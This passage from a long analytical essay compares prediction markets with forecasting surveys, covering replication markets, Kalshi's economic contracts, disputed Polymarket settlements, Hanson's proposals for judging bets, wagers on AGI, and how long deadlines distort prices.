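Some of those 25 findings may have been true. The organisers of the psychology and economics projects chose samples large enough to have about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one originally reported. But published effects tend to be exaggerated, and if the true effect was half as big, a repeat of that size would detect it only about 37% of the time. The 2018 social science project used larger samples, with a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size, and both the market and the survey did best there. With only 21 studies,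 that could be chance, but a forecaster who correctly believes in a finding will do badly if the repeat is too small to detect it.

The traders may have had little information to share with each other. Scientific papers report a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. Among the 46 findings with a p-value of 0.005 or lower, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of the other 57. Someone who predicted success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right 75 times out of 103, the same number as the market. Gordon and colleagues took the 0.005 cutoff from a proposal published in 2018, so they did not choose it to fit these data. However, forecasters in the earlier projects could not have read the proposal.

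Trading also improved the forecasts quickly, with about 65% of the eventual reduction in error coming in the first hour and 90% within the first week. No news arrived while the markets were open, because the results of the repeat studies were still secret, and everyone had links to the same papers and research plans. The markets therefore had no chance to absorb news quickly, which is one of their main advantages in elections.

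### Inflation, unemployment and interest rates

Economic statistics suit both markets and surveys because governments publish them on a fixed timetable, professional forecasters answer regular surveys about them, and the exchange Kalshi has listed contracts on many of them since 2021. Kalshi usually offers contracts at several thresholds, so the prices give probabilities for a range of outcomes. In one of its markets on the US central bank's interest rate, "above 4.00%" cost 40 cents and "above 4.25%" cost 22 cents, which implies an 18% chance that the top of the bank's target range would be above 4.00% but no higher than 4.25%.

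*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi's prices with several surveys. For interest rates about 150 days ahead, Kalshi's average error was very similar to that of the professional forecasters surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. For unemployment and for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, it was almost the same as that of Bloomberg's consensus of economists. For headline inflation, Kalshi was significantly more accurate than the Bloomberg consensus.

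Kalshi's most impressive result is that on the day before each interest rate meeting since 2022, the outcome its traders thought most likely was the one that happened. This was significantly better than forecasts from futures contracts on the same interest rate. But there have been only about thirty such meetings. Central bankers also usually make their decision fairly clear by the day before, so the 150-day comparison is a harder test, and there the market and survey were about equal.

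Traders can also read the economists' forecasts before they bet. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) compares Kalshi's inflation prices with Reuters polls of economists over 79 releases. After a surprising inflation figure, traders' average forecast for the next release did not systematically move away from the economists' consensus. Traders' prices also implied more uncertainty when the economists disagreed more. Traders may therefore have relied heavily on the surveys, as election bettors rely on polls. But the economists could also have been using Kalshi's prices, or both groups could have been using the same data.

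The clearest advantage of these markets is that they keep updating. The New York survey comes out about every six weeks, and Bloomberg collects its consensus shortly before each release. Before the July 2025 meeting, the implied chance of a rate cut rose to 25% after two Federal Reserve governors spoke, then fell after a strong jobs report. One survey before the speeches and another after the report would have missed the rise. But a price taken the night before a release can reflect news that came out after a survey taken several days earlier. To find out whether traders are better forecasters, researchers would have to compare the survey with the price from when the economists submitted their answers.

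A panel of finance professors was split in 2026 when the Kent Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked whether prediction markets give "substantially more accurate forecasts" of major economic variables than sources such as surveys of professional forecasters. The Center's summary, *Prediction Markets – Value and Regulation*, reports that 5% strongly agreed, 31% agreed, 37% were uncertain, 17% disagreed and 9% strongly disagreed, with answers weighted by respondents' stated confidence.

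The word "substantially" makes the result hard to interpret, because a professor who thinks markets are slightly better should disagree with the statement. Stefan Nagel of Chicago said markets were probably a little better and clearly more timely, but the evidence so far didn't justify "substantially". Sydney Ludvigson of New York University wrote only "samples too short". David Thesmar of MIT compared a market to an extra group of forecasters who have an incentive to be right but are not necessarily as well informed. He thought adding this group could only reduce the error. Dana and colleagues' mixture of prices and survey answers is good evidence for his view, at least on world events.

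### What money adds

The tournament's traders played for places on a leaderboard and in the elite group, and their markets did about as well as good surveys. Dana and colleagues cite two older studies, from 2001 and 2004, which found that play-money markets could be as accurate as real-money ones. So markets probably don't work mainly because people fear losing money. But leaderboards are an incentive too, and people who volunteer for a forecasting tournament probably already care about accuracy, so those who care less might need to be paid.

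Trading itself can also make markets more accurate, whether or not the prizes are large. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions*, each participant had a different part of the information needed to work out an asset's exact value. Prices from a continuous auction were clearly more accurate than any average of people's estimates that the experimenters tried. A plain average does badly here because each person's estimate leaves out what the others know, whereas traders can learn from one another's offers.

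Markets improve much less on surveys when most people have the same information. *Prediction Without Markets*, by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, covers thousands of sporting and film events. Dana and colleagues report that for American football, betting markets were only very slightly more accurate than opinion polls, and statistical models with two or three variables were nearly as accurate as the markets. Football fans see the same statistics and betting odds, much as the academics in the replication markets saw the same papers.

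Prices can be wrong even when traders bet real money. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices were informative, especially near closing, but that long shots were overpriced. Most of the money is also bet on questions that provide little of the information survey researchers want. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* estimates that sport accounts for roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% of Polymarket's.

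Crane and Strumpf, however, think weak incentives help explain why Kalshi's thinly traded House district markets did badly in 2024, though they can't rule out other causes. Bayesian Investor thinks real money would have made the tournament's traders more active. He also worries that the tournament's survey teams did well partly because nothing important depended on their answers. He thinks partisans would want to join the teams if governments used such forecasts to decide whether to go to war. He expects markets to resist that pressure better because anyone can profit by correcting a biased price. In the experiments on Manifold, small false price changes lasted for weeks, which suggests this protection is weaker than he supposes, although the experiments mostly used play money.

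No comparison in the tournament, the replication projects or the economic data isolates the effect of money. The replication traders could win money, but they also had more time to think and could see other people's prices, so money may not be why the market did slightly better than the survey. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people from one pool to four groups, all answering the same questions over the same months:

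| Method | Paid a flat fee | Paid according to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting survey | Brier scores and a leaderboard, $250 each | The same, with payments that depend on the Brier score and average $250 |
| Market with an automated dealer | Play money and a leaderboard, $250 each | The same, with play money that people can exchange for cash, averaging $250 each |

The difference between the two columns would measure the effect of money, and the difference between the two rows would measure the effect of trading. If paying for accuracy helped the survey as much as the market, the advocates of betting would be right about incentives but wrong that people need to bet. If it helped only the market, the benefit would depend on having a stake in a price. The researchers should choose the weighting and adjustment in advance and apply them identically to both surveys.

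Random assignment would leave out the main way money may help in real markets, which is by attracting informed people and deterring uninformed ones. A fifth group, open to anyone willing to bet their own money, would test this. If it were more accurate than the paid market in the table, the difference would come from who chose to trade and how much they were willing to risk.

The difference between prices and combined survey answers in Dana and colleagues' data was 0.017. At the same variability, the experiment would need about 430 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small. The Good Judgment Project produced 482 resolved questions over four seasons.

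## Writing terms that can be settled

Researchers could score everyone in these comparisons because each question had an answer that they could check. The organisers of the replication markets got such answers by asking about repeat experiments instead of the findings themselves. Anyone who wants to bet on a vague question has to replace it in a similar way with an event that people can observe, and choose a source that will report it, a date, a rule for unclear cases and someone to decide who has won.

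### From a vague question to a contract

Suppose John and Mary are arguing over whether AI is as capable as a person. They can't bet on the question as it stands, because both could look at the same machine and claim to have won. The table shows how they might turn it into a contract, and what they would give up with each choice.

| Choice | Wording they agree on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
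| Subject | AI can do the work of an office employee | Physical work, looking after children, and everything else people do outside an office |
| Event | One AI system completes at least 90% of 200 office tasks as well as a professional would | Noticing what needs doing, running a project for a year, getting on with colleagues |
| Source | A named testing institute publishes the result | Systems that developers keep private or never submit |
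| Date | By 31 December 2029 | The difference between "in 2031" and "never" |
| Unclear cases | No human help and at most $50 of computing per task; if the institute closes, everyone gets their money back | A system that passes at $60 per task |
| Decider | Three people whom both sides approve | John's and Mary's own judgment of what they see |

The finished contract is clear, but John and Mary may no longer disagree about its value. Suppose John thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will be as capable as a person by the end of 2029, in the sense he cares about. He also thinks the institute's test is hard. He gives a capable system a 60% chance of passing in time and a less capable one a 10% chance, so he values the contract at 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50 cents. Mary puts the chance of capable AI at only 20%, but she thinks developers can train a system to pass the test. She gives a capable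 system a 90% chance of passing and a less capable one a 40% chance, so she values the contract at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50 cents. Although they disagree strongly about the original question, they have no reason to bet against each other because they value the contract equally.

Policy writers have the same difficulty. In Hyperdimensional's *Prediction Markets and AI Diffusion*, Dean Ball recalls being invited to bet on whether SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, would lower Meta's share price. He opposed the bill, but for reasons that had little to do with Meta's shares, so winning or losing would have been weak evidence of whether he was right. He could have bet on hundreds of such side effects, but nobody has time to write and price all those bets.

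Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* sets four tests for a workable contract. People must be able to check the outcome, the source must keep measuring it in the same way, it must be hard for traders to manipulate, and enough people must want to trade. A contract on whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double by 2030 fails the first test, because nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI. A contract on whether official figures will show fewer than a certain number of people in a given occupation passes it, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes such figures every year for about 830 occupations. But the contract's price would not show how many of the lost jobs were due to AI rather than, say, a recession.

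Naming a source makes a contract easier to check, but traders then have to predict what the source will report, including its mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a Ukrainian town, as shown on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a respected research group. Russia was not close to taking the town, and the price was falling toward zero. A few hours before the deadline, the map changed to show the town in Russian hands. Polymarket paid "yes", the false advance disappeared from the map, and the institute called the change unapproved and dismissed a member of staff. Kalshi had a less suspicious problem with a contract on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience. The New York Times published one figure minutes after the ceremony and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi used the first to settle the contract.

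### Hanson's remedies

Hanson expected disputes over wording when he proposed betting on science in 1990. He first advises choosing claims close to direct observation, such as the angle of a chemical bond in a new molecule. He would have authors attach notes giving examples and the intended meaning of each word. Authors could earn a royalty whenever someone exchanged a full set of slips on their claim, one for each answer, for money at the bank, so they would compete to write clear claims. They could also bet that their own claim would not turn out to be too vague. He has no good answer to contracts whose fine print differs from their title, except that buyers should beware.

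If judges can also answer "too vague to judge", that answer has its own price. Suppose "yes" sells for 30 cents, "no" for 50 and "too vague" for 20. Someone who cares only about the original question can ignore the last price and calculate the chance of "yes" as 30 / (30 + 50), or 37.5%. The 20-cent price is also useful as a sign that the wording may be too vague to settle the bet.

Judges can also give partial verdicts. Hanson's judges give each answer a percentage, so if they find a claim 98% right, a $10 slip pays $9.80. In a borderline case, they could split the money 60–40, so a small difference in how they read one word would no longer decide who gets the whole stake.

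He hopes that most bets will never reach a judge. As evidence accumulates, opinions converge, the price moves close to 0 or 1, and traders sell. The judge's fee encourages this. Suppose the fee is 10% and everyone now agrees that it rained on Monday. John, who holds the "rain" slip, can wait for the verdict and collect $9. Or he can buy Mary's worthless "no rain" slip for 50 cents and take both to the bank, which always exchanges a pair for $10. That leaves him with $9.50, and Mary gets 50 cents instead of nothing. This doesn't help when both sides still expect to win, which is when people most need a judge.

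A small market may not be able to afford one. John and Mary's market holds $10, and its rules allow at most 10% for judging, or $1, but the meteorologist who will decide charges $5. To pay her out of a 10% fee, the market would need $50. Hanson's solution is an audit lottery:

1. The bank gambles the whole $10 at fair odds for a one-in-five chance of $50.
2. Four times in five it loses. Both slips become worthless, and nobody needs a judge.
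3. One time in five it wins, and each slip is now worth up to $50. The meteorologist takes her $5, and the winner gets $45.

If John is certain to win the argument, he expects a fifth of $45, or $9, the same amount he would get if the meteorologist charged $1 and there were no lottery. The method works for any fee. If a judge charged $5,000, the bet would need a one-in-5,000 chance of being played for $50,000, and John would still expect $9.

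But few people value a tiny chance of a large sum as highly as its average payout, and Hanson accepts that this limits the method. Without insurance, John would receive nothing four times in five even if he were right about the rain. He could insure himself by paying into a pot that the bank bets on the other side of the same lottery.

Hanson also wants judges to have something at stake. He would open an "appeals" market on the same question, which a separate group would judge much later or for a much higher fee. After announcing their verdict, the first judges would have to spend part of their fee betting that the second group will agree. A judge who had taken a bribe would then expect to lose her bet. Traders can also compare panels of judges. If a claim sells for 40 cents with one panel and 60 cents with another, traders evidently expect at least one panel to be biased. However many appeals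 there are, no other panel reviews the last one.

### Three settlements that traders disputed

Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, has mostly worn military-style clothes during the war with Russia and has vowed not to wear a suit until it ends. In 2025 a Polymarket contract asked whether he would be photographed or filmed in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. On 24 June he attended a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that seemed to be made of the same fabric. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* reports that the BBC called the outfit a suit. A menswear expert told Wired that it met the technical definition but that most people would not consider it one.

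Trading reached $242 million, and The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that more than 57% of that came in the last six days, after the period the question covered had ended. By then the clothes were on film, so people were betting on how the market would be ruled on. Polymarket settled it as "no" on 8 July.

Accounts differ on how the contract reached that result. The Defiant reports that it first resolved to "yes", and Astral Codex Ten that voters changed sides several times. The vote counts in Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* suggest otherwise. Voters rejected "yes" in all three disputes, by about 93%, 94% and 93%, so the "yes" that The Defiant reports was probably a proposed answer that somebody challenged. In May, voters had ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit. Traders seem to have expected the same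 ruling again, because "yes" never rose above 20 cents in the final days, regardless of the headlines.

The Venezuelan dispute was about what the United States intended. On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and Donald Trump said that the United States would run the country. According to Quartz, traders had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela in 2026, most of it on contracts that expired on 31 January. The rules defined an invasion as a "military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Polymarket said in a note that Trump's remark did not in itself turn a mission to seize Maduro into an invasion. The price of a "yes" contract fell below 5 cents, and Polymarket later settled the question as "no".

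Some traders accused Polymarket of changing the bet after the event. The definition had been there from the start, but it depended on intent, which can't be observed directly. Trump's remark was some evidence that he wanted control of the country, and his later retreat from it was evidence that he didn't. A contract on whether Maduro would lose power by the end of January was much easier to settle. One trader bet $32,000 on it hours before the raid and made about $400,000, according to Michigan Public's *A $400,000 profit on Maduro's capture raises insider trading questions on Polymarket* (2026).

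In the third case, the rules were clear but many traders hadn't understood them. A Kalshi contract on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would be out of office before 1 March 2026 drew more than $54 million. On 28 February an Israeli strike killed him. People who had bet on his departure expected $1 per contract, but Kalshi paid them only the last price before the news of his death. American law forbids contracts that let people profit from a death, so Kalshi's rules contained a "death carve-out". Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote, "We don't list markets directly tied to death," as quoted in Michigan Public's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader* (2026).

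Kalshi returned all trading fees and covered net losses, so no trader lost money. Chepkova (2026), in *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi*, reports that Polymarket, which ran a similar contract offshore, paid "yes" in full. Traders sued Kalshi the following week. According to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*, they argue that everyone, including Kalshi, understood that death was the most likely way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office. Mansour replies that the clause was on the market's page from the beginning.

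The clause also changed what the price meant. Suppose traders thought there was a 10% chance that Khamenei would leave office alive by the deadline and a 30% chance that he would die first. If he died, each contract would pay roughly its current price, p. The contract was therefore worth p = 0.10 + 0.30p, or about 14 cents. On an exchange without the clause, the same beliefs would give a price of 40 cents. Anyone who read Kalshi's price as the chance of a new leader in Iran would have greatly underestimated that chance, even though every trader had priced the contract correctly.

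### How token holders settle Polymarket disputes

At Kalshi, a staff member decides whether an event meets the rules. Polymarket leaves disputed cases to the owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome, and anyone who disagrees can challenge it. If the dispute goes to a vote, owners stake their tokens on an answer, and the losing side forfeits tokens to the winners.

This rewards people for voting with the majority, so each voter has to guess how the others will vote. Someone who thinks Zelensky wore a suit, but expects 90% of the votes to be "no", should vote "no". The designers rely on the truth being the easiest answer for strangers to agree on without talking to each other. An attacker who buys tokens to vote for a falsehood should lose them to the honest voters who turn up to vote against it. Tim Craig of DL News quotes a defender of the system who says voters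 also want to protect its long-run health. The token loses value if people stop trusting the votes.

But voters can converge on a past ruling as easily as on the truth, as the suit case suggests, or on a statement from Polymarket, which they nearly always follow. In March 2025 this went wrong in a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. According to Astral Codex Ten, holders of "yes" waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, then pushed for a "yes", citing an apparent agreement that had already collapsed. With two minutes left, an employee announced that the answer should be "no". It was too late for voters to switch, so Polymarket changed its own recommendation to "yes", and 99% of the vote went that way even though there was no deal.

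Critics also worry about large holders of UMA tokens. At the time of the suit dispute, all the tokens together were worth about $95 million, compared with $242 million of trading on that one contract. The top ten voters held tokens equal to about 30% of those cast in an average vote. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that nine holders controlled half the voting power by June 2026, when they were deciding whether an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz met a contract's demand for a "permanent" end to hostilities.

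The comparison with trading volume exaggerates the danger, because the same contract can change hands many times. An attacker would compare what he could win on his own contracts with what he could lose on his tokens. Suppose he owns $5 million in UMA and 10 million "yes" contracts that cost him 10 cents each. A false "yes" earns him $9 million. Even if the scandal halves the value of his tokens, he loses only $2.5 million. The token's value protects a contract only when the voters have little money bet on it.

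Hanson wanted jurors picked at random from a large population, who had never had a stake in the question. The UMA token holders who vote on disputed Polymarket questions volunteer, and they may be traders. Nobody has proved manipulation in the dispute over whether Zelensky wore a suit, and UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, calls the accusations meritless. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit, filed by July 2026, that alleges Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

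Better drafting can reduce disputes but can't eliminate them. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Polymarket couldn't settle a $59 million question about whether its American platform would go "live" that year. The company had opened the platform to a small group of testers in November. According to Astral Codex Ten, prediction market companies already obsess over their rules, and nobody can list every possible state of the world in advance. It mentions a proposal to have language models draft the rules, since they can write out pages of unlikely cases.

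### Two private bets

People who bet privately can agree on a procedure for choosing the winner when they can't agree on an event that would settle the bet. Rootclaim, a project founded by Saar Wilf that estimates the probabilities of competing explanations for disputed events, had concluded that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Peter Miller thought the virus had spread to people from animals. Wilf and Miller bet $100,000 each, agreed on two judges with scientific training, and argued the case in three long video sessions. In February 2024 both judges decided in Miller's favor.

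No new evidence had settled the origin of the virus, so Wilf and Miller had in effect bet on which of them would persuade the two judges after many hours of argument. The verdict in such a debate is a reasonable stand-in for the truth if the judges are able and the debaters equally skilled. Wilf did not accept that the procedure had worked. He kept his view and criticised the judges' handling of probabilities and the live format. The procedure was practical because the bet was large, and $200,000 justifies a lot of a judge's time. A $10 market that used an audit lottery to fund that much judging would have only a one-in-20,000 chance of getting the money.

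The LessWrong bet on UFOs relied on a deadline. In June 2023 a pseudonymous user of the forum offered to bet that some UFOs would turn out to have an explanation that would upset most people's picture of the world. The user would pay sceptics immediately, and they would pay back far more if such an explanation emerged within five years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the forum, accepted $1,000 and would owe $150,000 if he lost. He can expect to gain on average if he thinks the chance of losing is below about 0.7%.

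The five-year limit avoids most arguments about what "extraordinary" means, because the sceptics keep the money if nothing has changed by mid-2028. But it also means the sceptics could be wrong about UFOs and still win, for example if some UFOs are alien craft but no government admits it until 2030. Yudkowsky's odds therefore reflect how likely he thinks it is that such a discovery will be made and accepted by 2028, and he could rationally put a higher chance on an extraordinary explanation being true.

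### Betting on artificial general intelligence

People have tried two ways of settling bets about artificial general intelligence (AGI). One is to ask experts later. *Tricky Bets and Truth-Tracking Fields*, an essay written after a visit to Oxford in 2013, starts with quantum mechanics, where rival interpretations predict the same observations, so an experiment may never decide between them. But if physicists as a group tend to move towards the truth, two people can bet on whether more of them will hold a given view in 20 years. For smarter-than-human AI, the essay suggests that the two sides choose a group of experts and bet on whether the share who think it feasible will rise or fall.

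This depends on the field, and according to the essay, philosophy probably would not qualify. One reader commented that few physicists used to expect anything detectable at the horizon of a black hole, that many more did after a handful of papers, and that the number would probably fall again. The reply suggested polling experts after 15, 20 and 25 years to smooth out fashions. If nobody polled the experts at the start, the essay proposes asking them at the end how common the view used to be. But people misremember what their field once thought, so it would be better to run the first poll when the bet is made. Betting on the direction of change also works badly when experts already agree. If 95% of them think something is feasible today, a fall to 93% would decide the bet but would be little evidence against its feasibility.

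The other way is to name tests. In 2020 Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts and receive scores for accuracy, opened a question about when developers would announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system had to meet four conditions:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to;
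- match the top quarter of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

Language models had strong SAT scores by 2023, but the question was still open in 2025. By then the Loebner Prize had stopped running, so one of the conditions referred to a contest that no longer existed. Someone who expected machines to match people very soon might still have forecast a late date, because a developer would first have to take the trouble to test a system on an old video game. Ball complains that writing the rules for such questions means assuming a definition of AGI, which is a large part of what people disagree about.

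Markets with real money have mostly avoided the subject. Empiricrafting complains that Polymarket's AI questions are coarse, such as which company will have the best model by the end of June. It calls for contracts on particular benchmarks, such as the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles; on Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen; and on jobs and wages one, two and five years ahead. Few firms yet need to insure against AI's effects, and traders want a return for tying up money that long, so it proposes that AI companies and donors subsidise the markets. A Metaculus employee commented that the site already runs a tournament on jobs and automation, with $35,000 in prizes.

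Several narrow contracts together could restore some of the meaning that each one loses. If traders expected benchmark scores to rise quickly and employment to hardly change, a reader would learn that they doubted the scores would translate into work. But AI companies would be awkward sponsors of benchmark contracts, because they can train their systems on similar problems, decide when to submit those systems, and trade on what they know. Empiricrafting's test for manipulation favours employment figures, because no trader can hire or fire enough people to change the total for a large occupation.

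### Vague words in polls

Pollsters can ask the public "Is AI as capable as a person?" without defining its terms, because a poll, unlike a bet, doesn't have to be settled. But respondents still have to decide what the question means. Suppose half of them think of exams and half think of plumbing. If 70% of the first group and 10% of the second say yes, the result is 40%. The next year, news about AI passing exams leads 70% of people to think of exams and 30% to think of plumbing. The result is now 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 10 = 52%, a rise of 12 points, although nobody has changed their mind about exams or plumbing.

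A badly worded contract tends to get noticed because the losers complain, but a badly worded poll question may go unnoticed for years. The survey of AI researchers about full automation revealed the problem only because its designers had asked the question in two ways. Pollsters can also ask people what they had in mind, or show them an example and ask about that. Adding a question to a poll is easy, whereas each extra contract needs its own traders.

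When the dispute is about how people ordinarily use a word, a poll may be the best judge. The menswear expert claimed that most people wouldn't call Zelensky's outfit a suit, and a pollster could have checked this in a day by showing the photograph to 1,000 people chosen at random. Polymarket could have named such a poll in its rules, and a trader would have found it harder to influence than a vote among a few large token holders. If 45% had said it was a suit, a judge following Hanson's system could have paid 45 cents on the dollar. A similar poll would have been less useful for Venezuela, because the public knew no more than the traders did about what Trump intended.

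## How far away the payoff can be

A bet needs a deadline as well as a clear event. Suppose John bets Mary that AI will one day be as capable as a person, and they set no date. Mary can never collect, because John can always tell her to wait longer. A deadline lets her collect if AI hasn't become that capable by then, but the later it is, the longer both stakes lie idle. In Hanson's century-long market on continental drift, a sceptical geologist would have paid 80 cents for a contract that he was almost certain would pay $1. In a savings account at 4% a year, the same 80 cents would have grown to about $40 over the century.

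### What waiting costs

Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if some event has happened by then, safe savings earn 4% a year, and the exchange pays no interest on stakes. Since 67.6 cents in savings would grow to $1 by then, nobody should pay more than that for the contract today, even if the event is certain. A trader who gives the event a 5% chance will pay at most 3.4 cents for "yes" (5% of 67.6 cents) and at most 64.2 cents for "no" (95% of 67.6 cents).

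A "yes" and a "no" together cost $1, so "no" falls to 64.2 cents only when "yes" reaches 35.8. If "yes" sells for 20 cents, she thinks the price is four times too high, but she doesn't bet against it because she would have to pay 80 cents for a "no" she values at 64.2. The table shows how the range of prices at which she won't bet grows with the wait.

| Years until the contract pays | Most she will pay for "yes" | Most she will pay for "no" | "Yes" prices she leaves alone |
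|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 cents | 91.3 cents | 4.8 to 8.7 cents |
| 2 | 4.6 cents | 87.8 cents | 4.6 to 12.2 cents |
| 5 | 4.1 cents | 78.1 cents | 4.1 to 21.9 cents |
| 10 | 3.4 cents | 64.2 cents | 3.4 to 35.8 cents |
| 30 | 1.5 cents | 29.3 cents | 1.5 to 70.7 cents |

If D is today's value of a dollar paid on the deadline, the range of prices at which a trader won't bet on either side is 1 − D wide, whatever the trader believes. Two people will bet against each other for a $1 payout only if the sums they are willing to pay add up to at least $1, which means their probabilities must differ by at least 1/D − 1. At 4% annual interest, that is 48 percentage points for a ten-year bet. Beyond about 18 years, even someone certain of "yes" and someone certain of "no" could not both do better by betting than by leaving their money in the bank.

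Gebele and Matthes (2026) give a real example in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*. For months, "no" traded at around 96 cents in Polymarket's market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Buying "no" at that price earned about 4.2% by the time it paid, roughly what savings earned. The 4-cent "yes" price therefore reflected the interest traders could earn elsewhere, not a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

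### Selling early and staking shares

Hanson replied in 1990 that traders don't have to wait. People of fifty buy bonds that mature in forty years without expecting to live to ninety, because they can sell at any time. He estimated that the price of a bet on a question that takes ten years to resolve should move by about 1.5% a day, much as share prices do, which is enough to attract short-term speculators.

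But a bond that will pay $1 in ten years sells for only about 68 cents, and its price tends to rise as the date approaches, so each owner earns interest for the time she holds it. A pair of "yes" and "no" contracts costs the full $1 from the start. Someone who buys "no" at 80 cents and sells it for 80 cents a year later has lost a year's interest. Being able to sell early therefore helps people who expect news soon, but not people who only think the price is wrong. Hanson also conceded that less information comes out each year on longer questions, so traders have less to earn from it. A trader might even push the price up or down and hold it there, hoping that others will give up first.

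His better remedy is to stake shares instead of cash. A bank can split a share into two slips, one that delivers the share if the event happens and one that delivers it if not. Together the slips are always worth one share, so on average their owners earn what shareholders earn. The trader who thinks the event has a 5% chance would then pay up to 5% of a share for the "yes" slip and up to 95% for the "no" slip, however distant the deadline, so the range in the table disappears.

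Hanson made a bet of this kind with Joshua Fox on whether the first AGI to control more computing power than people do will be based on copies of human brains. According to Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future*, the loser will owe what $3,000 invested in S&P 500 index funds on the day of the bet is worth when the bet is settled. Neither man has to set money aside, but each has to trust the other to pay, perhaps decades later.

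Paying out in shares introduces a different error if the event would move share prices. Suppose the 5% trader thinks that shares will double by the deadline if AGI does not arrive and rise tenfold if it does. In units of today's share price, "yes" is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to her and "no" is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. "Yes" makes up 0.5/2.4 of the total, so she would pay up to 21% of a share for it. Reading that price as her probability would overstate it about fourfold.

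### Paying interest on stakes

Exchanges have chosen a simpler fix, which is to pay interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing this in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025 for selected long-running markets. Few long markets have resolved since, so Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested the policy on simulated traders. In each market, ten copies of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, each received $10,000 and a private clue about the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. They could trade contracts, put money into savings at 4%, or buy riskier assets with an expected return of 10%. Maresca ran 100 markets under each set of conditions.

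| | Pays in 4 days, no interest | Pays in 2 years, no interest | Pays in 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of traders' wealth in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |

The longer wait added 0.72 points of error, and interest removed 83% of that. Interest also brought most of the money back, which may matter more, because markets with little money in them are easier to push to a false price. The effect on accuracy was small partly because every trader had a good clue, and nobody trading on questions about the 2040s has one like it.

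Interest doesn't fully compensate human traders either. The exchanges calculate it on the contracts' current value, so someone who pays $500 for contracts that fall to $250 then earns interest on only $250. A trader who would otherwise have bought shares also gives up any return the shares would have earned above 4%.

### How much worse distant prices are

Errors are larger in real markets than in Maresca's. Page and Clemen (2013), whose study he summarises, examined 1,787 markets on Intrade. Prices were fairly reliable near the deadline, but more than 100 days ahead, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 points, always too close to 50. One reason is that correcting an overpriced long shot takes more money than correcting an underpriced one. Someone who thinks a 20-cent contract is worth 22 cents can buy it and expect a 10% gain. Someone who thinks it is worth 18 has to pay 80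 cents for a "no" they value at 82, and can expect a gain of only 2.5%.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured the same squeeze towards 50% in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. The correction uses the formula with which Dana and colleagues pushed survey averages away from 50%, and Le estimated a separate value of a for each subject and length of wait. Applying Le's values to a 70-cent Kalshi contract gives these chances of it paying, leaving aside any general tilt towards "yes" or "no":

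| Subject | 1 to 2 days before the market closes | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 81% |
| Sport | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 74% | 76% |
| Finance | 67% | 73% |
| Weather | 69% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 69% |

At the longer distance, prices in every subject were either too close to 50% or closer to it than they had been at the shorter distance. Having money tied up until the payoff can't explain much of this. Political prices were 8 points too low two days before the end, when waiting costs almost nothing, and a full year's wait at 4% interest accounts for only about 4 cents on the dollar.

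Gebele and Matthes tried to isolate the effect of waiting for payment on prices by studying Polymarket contracts that had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. These contracts were underpriced by about 1.7 cents more for each extra 100 days before payment. Adjusting the prices for a return of 3% to 7% a year, which they estimated from the most expensive contracts, removed between 48% and 88% of this pattern. However, they had excluded markets whose prices later reversed sharply. This leaves out many contracts that seemed nearly certain but failed, so the remaining ones look too cheap. The bias may be larger for long markets, which have more time to reverse.

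Their average Brier score was 0.032 for contracts within 30 days of payment and 0.107 for those more than 180 days away. Adjusting for the wait improved the second figure by only 0.6%, so prices far from payment were less accurate mainly because distant events are harder to predict.

### Cutting a long question into short ones

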